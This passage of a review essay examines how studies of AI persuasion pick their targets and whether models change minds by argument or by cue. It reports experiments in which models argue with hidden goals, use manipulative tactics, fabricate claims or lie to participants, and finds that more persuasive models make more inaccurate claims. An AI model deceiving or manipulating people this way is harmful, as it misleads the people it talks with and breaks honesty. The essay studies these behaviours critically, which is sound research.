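| Certainly reliable | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Even chance of being reliable | 65% | 55% | 10 points |

A speaker's reliability changes how much an argument is worth, so the effects of source and argument do not simply add up. In the basic Bayesian theory, a rational person uses both, and her involvement in the issue should not change how much weight she gives each. The theory also implies that a person who follows an expert on a subject she knows little about may be reasoning well.

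The uninvolved students in the 1984 study, who were persuaded more by nine weak arguments than by three, may have been rational by Bayesian standards. If each weak argument multiplied the odds by 1.5, and the arguments were independent, three would raise a 50 percent belief to 77 percent and nine would raise it to 97 percent. The involved students, who agreed less after nine weak arguments, could have been rational too, because someone who offers nine weak arguments and no strong one probably doesn't have a strong one.

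Madsen and Wong (2023), in *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model*, tested the two theories on the same people. They recruited 260 adults online and showed them four invented stories about a woman choosing headphones, hiking shoes, a stock or a racehorse to bet on. For half the participants, the women knew the subject and had a lot at stake in the choice. For the other half, neither was true. In each story a man recommended one option. He was either trustworthy and expert or neither, and his argument used either data or personal opinion. Participants estimated how likely the woman was to take his advice.

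On average, a reliable man raised that estimate by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an unreliable one lowered it by 0.17. Strong arguments raised it by 0.11, while weak ones lowered it by 0.01. The man's reliability and the strength of the arguments both mattered whether or not the woman was knowledgeable and had a lot at stake. Adding her situation to the statistical model increased the variation it explained only from 55 to 56 percent. The Bayesian predictions matched the average responses well.

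Madsen and Wong conclude that the results support the Bayesian model and contradict the ELM. They also cite earlier failures, including a 2007 study in which the ELM did not fit how children and young adolescents responded to advertising. But Madsen and Wong's participants judged what a woman in a story would do. The experiment varied how much reason she had to think, and the participants had nothing at stake in either version. The experiment therefore shows what people expect involved and uninvolved reasoners to do, which may differ from what they do when a decision affects them. Madsen and Wong acknowledge that reading about another person may not be an ideal way to vary elaboration.

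They also tested a stricter ELM than the one Petty and Cacioppo defended in 1986. Their version predicts that argument quality matters only when people think hard, and the source only when they don't. The large advantage of sources over arguments is also uncertain, because each man's reliability was described in two statements and his argument in one.

One result fits neither theory neatly. When the woman was knowledgeable and had a lot at stake, the gap between strong and weak arguments was larger for a reliable man (0.19) than for an unreliable one (0.08), as the Bayesian model predicts. When she was not, participants treated the source and the argument as separate influences that added up. Madsen and Wong suggest that working out what a source implies about an argument takes effort, and that people expect it only from someone with a reason to do it. A Bayesian theory would then need something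 like elaboration to explain when people use the source to judge the argument.

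## Are the weakly held and invented claims in AI tests low-involvement targets?

In the classic experiments, researchers controlled involvement by deciding whether the same exam would affect the students who heard about it. In most of the AI tests described below, researchers instead choose a target and try it on people who may or may not have anything at stake. Some choose policy questions that few people have thought about, and others make up the product or proposal that the AI system argues for. If people have little at stake in these targets, as with the exam that was ten years away, their opinions might depend mostly on cues. But people can have a lot at stake in a claim they have never heard before.

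### What AI tests try to persuade people of

In April 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an early test, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. The company's researchers picked 28 topics, including content moderation, ethical guidelines for space exploration and the use of AI-generated content, and wrote one claim on each side of every topic. One of the 56 claims was "emotional AI companions should be regulated". Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it of about 250 words, written by a person or a model, and then rated their support again. The models are long out of date, but the test is a clear example of researchers choosing weakly held claims on purpose.

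Google DeepMind researchers invented some of the targets in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In the finance task, Americans divided an imaginary $1,000 between two made-up funds, one safe and one risky, and then chatted with a model that had a hidden instruction to argue for one of them. In the health task, people compared two made-up supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects. The policy task used real national policies, but the organizations participants could donate to afterwards did not exist.

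Other tests use even narrower targets. In the sample conversations in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), one speaker tries to persuade another to support a lettered proposal for regulating language models, such as Proposal A. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the target is the answer to a question. The researchers instructed the AI system to make people choose a particular answer, whether or not it was correct, and allowed it to lie.

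*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest tests, used real political issues. Its experiments involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and covered 707 issues, which the researchers had balanced politically. A set that large presumably contains both issues that divide the country and issues that most participants had never considered.

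Several smaller studies also used real policies. *Tailored Truths* (2025) included the claim that the law should allow people to import prescription drugs. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), a study in Hebrew, used questions that are controversial but close to daily life, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), each participant and a chatbot discussed policy proposals from one of twelve topics.

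Some researchers have deliberately chosen issues that people fight about. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) used a $15 federal minimum wage and in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) used the question of whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), some of the propositions concern a real decision in the participant's own life, which makes them far more personally relevant than the ten-year exam.

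### Why researchers choose weakly held or invented claims

Part of the reason is ethical. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they settled for choices that only seemed to carry a small risk. A participant who leaves the finance task wrongly convinced that the risky fund is the better investment cannot buy it, but someone wrongly convinced that a real medicine was useless could stop taking it, even after the researchers explained the deception.

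Inventing a target also lets researchers control what participants know about it. Participants have no experience of a fund that doesn't exist and can't check the AI system's claims about it. In the policy task, Akbulut and colleagues forbade participants to leave the browser window, to stop them looking up the fictitious organizations.

Anthropic's researchers had a different reason for choosing less polarized topics. They expected opinions to be easier to change where there had been less public debate, and entrenched opinions on controversial issues to reduce the effect of any argument. Less polarized topics suit a test meant to rank models, since differences between models are easier to detect when people's opinions move. But the results are of little use for judging persuasion on controversial issues. Axios pointed out in *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024)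 that they left the effect of chatbots on "today's most contentious debates" unclear in an election year.

These are good reasons for choosing a target, but not for thinking that participants won't care about it. A claim can be safe to test and easy to change and still be about something the participant wants.

### Six ways in which targets differ

People tend to describe a target with a single word such as "weak", "neutral" or "low-stakes", which runs together six properties:

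- **Personal consequences:** whether the issue affects results the person wants. This is what the classic experimenters varied.
- **Link to values:** whether the issue touches principles the person has held for a long time.
- **Strength of existing opinion:** how certain the person is, and how committed to staying that way.
- **Prior knowledge:** what the person knew about the issue before the test.
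- **Polarization:** how far the public divides into opposed camps.
- **Reality:** whether the policy, product or fact exists outside the test.

Having a stake in an issue is different from having an opinion or knowledge about it. A patient choosing between two operations has a great deal at stake but may have no opinion and know nothing about either, while someone who insists that Pluto is a planet may have a strong opinion and considerable knowledge but nothing to lose. Polarization describes a population, so it doesn't show what any one participant thinks. A country can be bitterly divided over a minimum wage even though many of its citizens have barely thought about it.

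The table compares some classic issues with the AI targets on the six properties. The entries for the AI targets are judgments about a typical participant, based on the content of the claims. The researchers did not measure most of these properties.

| Target | Personal consequences | Link to values | Existing opinion | Prior knowledge | Polarization | Real? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam next year | High | Low | Weak | Low | Low | Invented proposal |
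| Exam in ten years | Low | Low | Weak | Low | Low | Invented proposal |
| Abortion | Varies | High | Strong | High | High | Yes |
| Rules for space exploration | Low | Low to moderate | Weak | Low | Low | Yes |
| Made-up investment funds | Low | Low | Almost none | None of the funds, some of investing | None | No |
| Made-up sleep supplements | Moderate for bad sleepers | Low | Almost none | None of the products, some of sleep | None | No |
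| Answer to a quiz question | Low | Low | Varies | Varies | Usually none | Yes |
| 707 UK political issues | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies | Yes |
| $15 minimum wage | High for low-paid workers | High | Varies | Moderate | High | Yes |
| Whether feminism has gone too far | Varies | High | Often strong | Moderate | High | Yes |
| Decision in one's own life | High | Varies | Varies | High | Usually none | Yes |

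The first two rows differ in only one column, and that difference was enough to change whether students responded mainly to the arguments or to the source. The row for the space exploration rules is nearly the same as the one for the ten-year exam. The supplements are harder to classify because they are completely invented but might still matter to someone who sleeps badly.

### Unfamiliar claims can still involve people

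Johnson and Eagly's meta-analysis gives better evidence on this question than any comparison of single studies. In 15 of its 20 studies of outcome-relevant involvement, students knew little or nothing about the issue, and in the other five they knew a moderate amount.

All 20 studies varied involvement by describing different consequences of the proposal, and none gave the involved students a more familiar issue. In those 15 studies, then, the students with a lot at stake knew as little about the issue as the students with little at stake. The finding that a personal stake makes good arguments more persuasive comes mostly from people reading about something unfamiliar, so a claim isn't low-involvement just because it is unfamiliar.

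Invented claims can also be high-involvement. The chancellor's plan to introduce an exam was part of a cover story, and the Edge razor did not exist. Involvement depended on whether the students thought the exam might apply to them or expected to choose a razor to take home.

A stake may even matter most for unfamiliar targets. In Johnson's dissertation experiments, a stake increased the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones only among people who knew little about the topic. If that holds for AI tests, small differences in how much participants think a made-up product matters to them could strongly affect how they respond to arguments for it.

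In Akbulut and colleagues' health task, such differences could arise without anyone planning to vary involvement. Participants chose sleep, digestion or inflammation as their topic, and the researchers offered the choice to make sure people would be engaged. A participant who picked sleep because she lies awake at night had a reason to care which supplement worked, while another may have picked it because it was first on the list.

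The two tasks with invented products also produced different results. Participants either chatted with a model or read static information cards. One version of the model was instructed to use manipulative tactics, and the other was given only a hidden goal. In finance, both versions were better than the cards at changing people's views and at getting them to stake a small bonus on their choice. In health, the version with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already leaned toward. The manipulative version was better than the cards at reversing preferences, but neither version reliably made people more willing to pay for the product.

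This is a reason not to treat "invented" as a single kind of target, but it doesn't show that the health participants were more involved. The cards also differed between the tasks, with analysts' opinions in finance and reviews from a fictional focus group in health, so the models may have had stronger competition in one of them. Outcomes varied with the participants' country too, with 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries showing a significant difference.

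### Invented claims may meet no resistance

Unlike many targets in AI tests, the exam proposal also gave students reasons to dislike it, since few people want an extra requirement for graduation. Petty and Cacioppo could therefore see strong arguments move students toward something they would otherwise oppose, and weak arguments leave them as opposed as before or more so.

Johnson and Eagly worried that this reluctance might depend on involvement. Students told that the exam is coming to their own university may dislike it more, before hearing any argument, than students told that it is coming to another one. In that case the manipulation would change both how much students think and how reluctant they are at the start. The no-message group in the 1981 experiment was too small to show whether this happened.

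A participant has no such reason to resist a made-up fund. She read a short description of it a few minutes ago and has no money in it. If a model then argues for the fund and she raises her allocation, the model may only have given her information she lacked. She could still be weighing the arguments carefully, so an easy change of mind isn't evidence that cues produced it. But the size of the change is hard to compare with a change on an issue people had reasons to oppose.

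The way researchers count changes can hide this difference. Akbulut and colleagues recorded a "flip in belief" when a participant crossed the midpoint of a 0-to-100 scale in the direction the model was pushing. A flip on a national policy might mean that someone abandoned a position she had defended for years, while a flip on the funds might mean that she put 45 percent of an imaginary sum into the risky fund, based on a few lines of text, and later put in 55.

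Even on contested issues, a recorded opinion may not reflect a real attitude. In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues always had the chatbot argue against the participant's own view, and the survey question did not allow a neutral answer. This is a sensible way to give the chatbot a position to argue against. But people who had no view on in-state tuition still had to pick a side, so some of the opinions the chatbot changed were probably what Converse called nonattitudes.

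### What the test setting adds

In a laboratory or a paid online study, people might give careful attention even to a target they don't care about. The students in the 1981 exam experiment were asked to rate the broadcast quality of a recording, which if anything directed their attention to the speaker's voice. Participants in an AI test usually discuss the issue itself with a partner who answers them. *DeliberationBench*, for example, encouraged people to treat the chatbot as a discussion partner on their assigned policy topic. Such a conversation probably produces more elaboration than listening to a tape about an exam ten years away, even if people have equally little at stake.

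Hackenburg and colleagues have some evidence that participants were interested. Participants earned the same fixed fee whether they stopped after two turns or continued to the limit of ten, yet the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers took this to mean that people found discussing politics with AI engaging. That seems right, but people can enjoy a conversation, or be curious about what the AI will say next, without weighing its arguments. Conversation length is weaker evidence of interest in studies that require a minimum number of turns, such as the five in Akbulut and colleagues' tasks.

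Participants' short replies suggest a more passive role. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, the median participant typed 68 words and the median chatbot 757. Sixty-eight words is enough to raise an objection or two, or to type a string of replies like "ok, good point". People can think hard without typing much, so the word counts don't show how much elaboration took place, but they make it hard to argue that having to reply forces people to think.

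Conversations persuade people more than static text. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first study, GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale with a 200-word message and by about 9 points in conversation. Extra elaboration could explain the difference, but so could the additional material a chatbot supplies over seven turns and its ability to answer a person's actual objections.

#### Money and attention checks

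Payment raises involvement only if people know, while they are listening, that their money depends on getting the answer right. In the razor experiment, the students knew before they opened the booklet that they would be choosing a razor. In Akbulut and colleagues' finance task, participants settled on their final allocation and then learned that they had a bonus they could invest in it. The bonus is a good measure of whether people would act on their new opinion, but they learned about it after the conversation, so it could not have made them think harder about the model's arguments.

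Attention checks have a similar limitation. The finance task included a multiple-choice quiz to check that people understood how the investment worked. Someone could pass it without asking whether the model's case for the risky fund was any good, like Petty and Cacioppo's student who understands every exam question and still answers "b".

As a check, Anthropic's researchers showed some participants arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found that opinions hardly changed. This rules out the possibility that people were moving the scale at random or raising their rating after reading any argument at all. But people already know when water freezes, so they would reject the argument whether or not they usually weigh arguments carefully. The same person might accept an argument about space exploration because it sounded authoritative, and the check would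 miss this because it only covers claims people are sure about.

#### Being watched and being warned

A chat may also produce impression-relevant involvement. Johnson and Eagly noted that people who know a discussion partner's position tend to shift toward it before the discussion, and that their opinions largely revert if the researchers cancel it. In an AI test, the chatbot's position soon becomes obvious, so some agreement might be politeness toward the chatbot or the researchers. Anthropic's researchers raised the second possibility, suggesting that some participants may have felt obliged to report a change to seem persuadable.

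Repeated questions could add to this pressure. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, participants rate their support for the proposition after every message they receive, which reminds them each time that the researchers are interested in their opinion. It may also keep them thinking about the proposition. This concern is more speculative than the others, because it isn't known whether people care what a chatbot thinks of them as much as they care what a human discussion partner thinks.

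Warnings vary between studies too. The instructions to the AI system in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* describe a participant who has signed a waiver and knows that the system may lie. Akbulut and colleagues told participants that they were trying out a new investment or health platform, and didn't reveal the model's goal until the debriefing. People who distrust a source sometimes read its message more carefully, so the waiver may raise elaboration even on a trivial question. Johnson and Eagly excluded conditions in which researchers had warned people about the message, because they considered such conditions atypical of persuasion research. Their averages may therefore be a poor guide to AI tests that begin with a warning.

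### Whether AI researchers have measured involvement

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared AI systems with human persuaders. They describe the ELM, including the role of personal relevance. However, they recorded study features such as the model, type of conversation, message length and domain, but not how much the issue mattered to participants or how closely they attended to it.

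The results varied widely between studies. The AI model, the type of conversation and the domain together explained about 82 percent of that variation, but with only 12 estimates, part of that fit could be due to chance. Domain is also a crude stand-in for involvement, because the "other" category contains both propaganda and quiz questions, and a health message may be about the reader's own illness or somebody else's.

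Some studies measure things close to involvement. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* recorded people's opinions and their confidence in them, before and after the conversation. Confidence is part of how strongly people hold an opinion, and strength may affect how far an AI system can move them. A single rating from 0 to 100 can't show that strength, because one person may answer 50 after years of being torn over the minimum wage and another because she has never thought about it.

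Asking people how confident they are also can't replace asking what they have at stake. Someone choosing between two treatments for her own illness may have no confidence in either, yet have a strong reason to listen carefully to the case for each.

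## Do AI systems change minds by argument or by cue?

Few AI persuasion tests record what participants have at stake, so researchers look for other signs of why a message persuades people. Some compare a conversation with a single message, assuming that people who must reply think harder. Others count the facts an AI system gives, forbid it to give any, or limit how much it can write. The results are hard to interpret because facts, length and conversation can all work either as arguments or as cues.

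### A conversation meant to make people think

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, used GPT-4 to test the elaboration likelihood model (ELM) and the idea that people find a message more persuasive if it is tailored to them. They registered their design and predictions in advance, then ran two experiments in May 2024. Participants were Americans who roughly matched the census on gender, age and race, with an even balance of Republicans and Democrats.

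The first experiment, with 1,862 people, was about immigration. The second, with 1,819, was about teachers bringing their own social and political views into the classroom. Everyone first answered three questions on the issue, such as whether the United States should admit more or fewer immigrants. GPT-4 then argued against their view, or for one side if they were neutral.

The team randomly assigned people to four kinds of persuasion. One group read a generic message, and another read a message that GPT-4 had tailored to their age, religion, income, party and other details. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued for the opposing position. A fourth had a six-turn motivational interview, a counseling method, in which GPT-4 had instructions not to introduce new arguments and asked questions meant to bring out people's own reasons for changing their minds. Two control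 groups read or chatted about board games.

Argyle and colleagues expected effects to grow from the generic message to the tailored message, the debate and then the interview, but they did not find that order. The treatments moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the scale compared with the control groups, and the generic message did about as well as the tailored message and the debate. The interview was often the weakest, and its effect on immigration attitudes was not significant. The experiments were large enough to detect differences between treatments of more than about 1.5 points.

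The treatments had similar effects on people's willingness to vote for a candidate who shared the AI system's position. They had less effect on how reasonable and worthy of respect people considered their opponents, and these judgments became significantly more favorable only after the conversations about teaching.

The team concluded that the ELM might need revising or replacing, but urged caution because chatting with an AI system is only one way to raise elaboration.

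### Why this was not a test of involvement

None of these experiments used a low-involvement issue. Argyle and colleagues chose immigration because it is consistently important in American politics, and classroom politics because it divides the parties and had featured in recent debates. They asked people how important the issue was to them, but did not give some people more at stake than others. Everyone was in roughly the position of the students in the 1981 experiment who were told the exam might start next year. Many participants probably also had values at stake, which made people harder to persuade in Johnson and Eagly's meta-analysis.

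The experiments did not vary elaboration directly either. The team varied the format of the message, expecting conversation to increase elaboration. But having to reply doesn't guarantee that people think, and a person may think carefully about a single message.

The experiments were meant to keep argument quality the same across treatments. To check this, the team had GPT-4o summarize in one sentence the main argument each person had received, and the summaries were similar in content across treatments. Keeping quality the same is sensible when comparing formats, but without deliberately weak arguments, the experiments cannot show whether people in conversations distinguished good reasons from bad ones more sharply than people who read a message.

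The ELM predicts that more thought makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. These effects can cancel out, as they did in the exam experiment, so more elaboration doesn't necessarily produce more persuasion on average. If participants found some of GPT-4's arguments strong and others weak, conversation could have made them think harder without changing the average effect. This is more likely when the AI system argues against people's existing views, because thinking harder may bring more objections to mind. Argyle and colleagues cite research in which elaboration increased resistance.

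They add that when conversations do persuade people more, the reason may be social pressure, motivation or cues about the source. They suggest that elaboration may need more internal motivation than a randomized experiment like theirs provides. Involvement is one source of that motivation, so their results don't show whether conversation would have made more difference for people with a new personal stake in the issue.

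The result also conflicts with the much larger 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, where conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than single messages from the same models. The amount of content may explain the difference. The first team prompted GPT-4 to mimic citizens' ordinary attempts at persuasion, and the main arguments were similar in every format. In the larger study, the AI system had several more turns to add material in a conversation, and many of its prompts encouraged it to do so.

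### More facts, more persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models to find out what made some AI systems more persuasive than others. In each conversation, they gave the model one of eight sets of instructions, chosen at random.

| Strategy | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information | Present many high-quality facts and much evidence |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out and listen to the person's views before arguing |
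| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative |
| Norms | Show that other people, especially similar ones, agree |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position with the person's core values |
| Debate | Combine techniques taken from debates in the UK Parliament |
| Mega | Choose freely among all of the above |
| None | Be as persuasive as possible, with no particular strategy |

The information strategy worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction, but if the model told stories poorly or handled moral language clumsily, this is weak evidence of how well these methods work for people who are good at them.

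The team then used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in each of about 91,000 conversations, as a measure of information density. Its counts had a correlation of 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers, where 1 is perfect. Strategies that produced more claims also persuaded people more, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. Information density accounted for 44 percent of the variability in persuasive effects across all the conditions tested, and 75 percent among models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively.

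These figures are strong evidence that instructions to give facts make models more persuasive, but weaker evidence that the number of facts is the reason. The researchers randomized the instructions but not the number of claims in each reply, and an instruction to give evidence probably also changes the length, tone and structure of the replies. The correlation between density and persuasion across strategies was 0.77, but with only eight strategies, the 95 percent interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99.

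Another result from the study suggests that claims are only part of the explanation. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would persuade people. At each turn it scored at least 12 candidate replies, and the AI system sent the highest-scoring one. Among the open models, this added 2.32 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points. The 0.30 figure comes from comparing strategies, so it may not apply exactly here, but the reward model was probably also selecting for something other than the number of claims.

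#### The cost in accuracy

Persuasive models also made more false claims. A version of GPT-4o that could search the web rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the team counted any claim above 50 as accurate. Overall, 81 percent of claims were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation and only 62 percent were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other strategies. GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped similarly, from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another.

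Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. The AI system would make 22.5 claims per conversation, about 30 percent of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16 percent of them inaccurate. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

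### When the AI system cannot use facts

If facts are what persuade people, an AI system should be less persuasive without them. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this in experiments on national elections. People in the United States, Canada and Poland talked with an AI system that argued for one of two leading candidates. From the conversations, the team concluded that the models persuaded people mostly with relevant facts and evidence, and made little use of sophisticated psychological techniques.

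A referee of an earlier version, which covered only American experiments, objected that this evidence was correlational. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, the referee points out that observing which strategies an AI system used does not show which ones changed people's minds, and asks for an experiment that assigns strategies at random. The published article includes two such experiments, one in Canada and one in Poland. In each, some participants talked with a model instructed to avoid facts and evidence.

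The table shows results for how people said they would vote if the election were held that day. The effect is the difference between people whose AI system argued for the candidate and those whose AI system argued for the rival.

| Candidate the AI system argued for | Effect on stated vote | When the model had to avoid facts |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Carney (Canada) | 8.4 points | No significant difference |
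| Pierre Poilievre (Canada) | 9.8 points | 6.9 points smaller |
| Rafał Trzaskowski (Poland) | 9.5 points | No significant difference |
| Karol Nawrocki (Poland) | 6.3 points | No significant difference |

Facts made the case for Poilievre more persuasive. The share of participants who said they would vote for him rose by 7.2 points after a conversation with the ordinary model, but by only 2.5 points when the model had to avoid facts. For the other three candidates, Lin and colleagues found no significant difference in stated votes.

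That does not show that facts were useless for those three, because the tests were imprecise. The effect for Trzaskowski could plausibly have been between 4.5 and 14.4 points, so the experiment could have missed quite a large reduction. Stated vote is also a coarse measure, because people can become much warmer toward a candidate without switching to him. The team also asked people to rate their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100, which would pick up smaller changes.

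Even a large reduction in persuasion would be consistent with both routes. A model that cannot mention facts loses its best arguments and also sounds less well informed, so it would be less persuasive both to people who weigh the case for Poilievre and to people who go by a general impression of expertise.

### Weighing the claims or counting them

In discussing their results, Hackenburg and colleagues cite the ELM as one of the theories in which substantive information can be especially persuasive. The ELM predicts this for people who think about the information. For people who don't, it predicts that a long list of claims can work as a cue, as the nine weak arguments did in Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 experiment.

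Suppose two residents each talk with an AI system about a plan to close their main street to cars, and it makes 25 claims to each of them in nine minutes. One considers the claim that shop takings rose by 12 percent in another town, asks whether that town had better parking, and decides that the comparison is fair enough. The other skims the replies, notices that the system has a number for everything, and concludes that there must be a good case for the plan. Both raise their support by ten points. Because both received 25 claims, the count can't show which of them weighed the arguments.

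People reported learning more in the conversations with more claims. This is consistent with persuasion by argument, but people can learn what a message says without being persuaded by its content.

#### Why false claims don't settle it

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that AI systems are equally persuasive when they tell the truth and when they lie. This may suggest that people were not weighing the claims at all, but it does not necessarily settle whether argument or cue changed their minds.

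But a false claim can be a strong argument, because argument quality in these experiments doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. A participant who hears that a policy cut hospital waiting times by a third may think carefully about what that means for her family. If she can't check the number, thinking carefully will lead her to the same conclusion whether or not it is true.

The most direct test of false claims was also weak. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It was 0.73 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information instructions, but the difference was not significant. The instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the conversations could hardly have differed much in persuasion, however people processed the claims.

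Accuracy differed somewhat more in other comparisons in the study. One method of training models on earlier persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points without making them significantly more persuasive. Across conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict greater persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. This suggests that the falsehoods were a byproduct of making many claims and that the models did not need them to persuade people. The result doesn't show how participants judged the claims.

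A better test would compare claims that people can see are weak with claims they can see are strong. The four sets of experiments covered in this section, on GPT-4, political issues, elections and expert persuaders, varied the format, strategy, accuracy or amount of what the AI system wrote, but none compared strong arguments with weak ones.

### Expert persuaders and a word limit

The best evidence that the amount of material causes persuasion comes from an experiment that limited that amount. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in four preregistered experiments, in which they tried to persuade 6,923 people. The models included ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the results are more current than those of the 2025 studies.

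In the experiments on policy attitudes, people rated one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with a person or an AI system. The AI systems used the information strategy that had worked best in 2025. Some human persuaders were ordinary online workers, and others had done well in a persuasion tournament among 1,154 such workers. The strongest group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They voted on which issues everyone would argue about, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000.

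| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | Lead of the AI systems (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Effects are measured relative to a chat with ChatGPT-4o on a neutral topic. In a separate experiment, AI systems were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

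The debaters took about 95 seconds over each reply and averaged 54 words. The AI systems replied almost immediately and averaged 294 words. Over six turns, an AI system wrote nearly 1,800 words and a debater a little over 300.

To see whether this difference mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI systems down. In one condition, each reply was about as short and slow as a debater's (51 words and 92 seconds on average). The AI systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The slowed systems were 4.2 points less persuasive than the ordinary ones. Conversations with the slowed and ordinary systems both lasted about six and a half turns, so the drop wasn't caused by people giving up sooner.

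This experiment has an advantage over the 2025 count of claims because the researchers set the limit themselves. It shows that length and speed together caused much of the AI systems' effect, but not which aspect of the combination mattered. A model limited to 51 words has to leave out facts, explanations and answers to objections, and its shorter replies also look less thorough. Someone who weighs arguments would have fewer to weigh, and someone who assumes a longer case is stronger would also be less impressed. The delay may also have made the conversation more tedious.

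The coaching experiment had a similar result. Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours practicing with the AI system that had beaten them, reading their old conversations and seeing what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, a rise of 54 percent from roughly three, but were not significantly more persuasive. At the 2025 estimate of 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims should have added only about half a point. The actual gain was one point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the result neither supports nor contradicts the idea that each claim adds a little.

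#### Who the extra material helped most

AI systems had a larger lead with people who knew less about the issue beforehand (7.0 points) than with people who knew more (5.4). Hackenburg and colleagues tested 14 characteristics of the people being persuaded, and only prior knowledge and prior agreement with the position reliably changed the size of the lead. The lead was larger among people who agreed less, perhaps partly because those who already agreed had less room to move.

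The difference by knowledge also fits both accounts. People who know little about an issue are less able to evaluate claims, so they may rely more on how many there are. But they also have more to learn, and a new fact should affect a careful reader more than one the reader has already considered. In Johnson's dissertation experiments, knowledge made a difference in the same direction, but he had varied argument strength, so he could tell that people were responding to the arguments.

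### Does it matter that the speaker is an AI system?

Knowing that a message comes from an AI system may also act as a cue. A referee in the *Peer Review File* on the election experiments suggested that people might see an AI system as more objective than a person and trust it for that reason, an idea researchers call the machine heuristic. Another referee thought people might instead discount what an AI system tells them because its factual errors are well known. Each prediction could be true of some people.

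Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI system would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Their beliefs about AI therefore can't explain the difference in effect between the ordinary model and the one that avoided facts, unless people trust an AI system more on facts than on other matters. But those beliefs could have raised or lowered the effects of both models. The warning may also have made some participants read more carefully.

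At the end of their experiments, Argyle and colleagues asked participants who they thought had written the messages, and a chatbot was one of the possible answers. This measures beliefs about the author but does not vary them. People who found a message unconvincing may have decided afterwards that a machine wrote it, so a correlation between that belief and persuasion would not show that the belief affected persuasion. The team also cites a 2023 article by Palmer and Spirling. According to its title, language models can argue convincingly about politics and "humans dislike AI authors", though people may dislike an author and still accept the argument.

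To measure the effect of an AI label, a researcher has to attribute the same text to an AI system for some readers and to a person for others, as Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman did with the source of their tape. The researcher would also need strong and weak versions of the text. If the AI label increased agreement with both versions, it would be working as a simple cue. If it widened the gap in agreement between them, it would be making people think harder or trust their own reactions more.

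The slowed AI systems in the 2026 experiment provide some indirect evidence against the cue explanation. If people found a case more convincing just because an AI system was making it, these systems should have kept some of their lead over the debaters, but they didn't. However, a partner who takes a minute and a half to write 51 words may seem human, so slowing the systems may have removed the cue along with the extra words.

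### What the wording of a message leaves open

Many researchers study persuasion by classifying what AI systems write. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) measured how often models use persuasive techniques without being asked. They turned 40 posts from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and explanations of everyday questions, into opening questions. They then simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with a language model playing the user. For comparison, they told the model being tested to be persuasive in some of the conversations.

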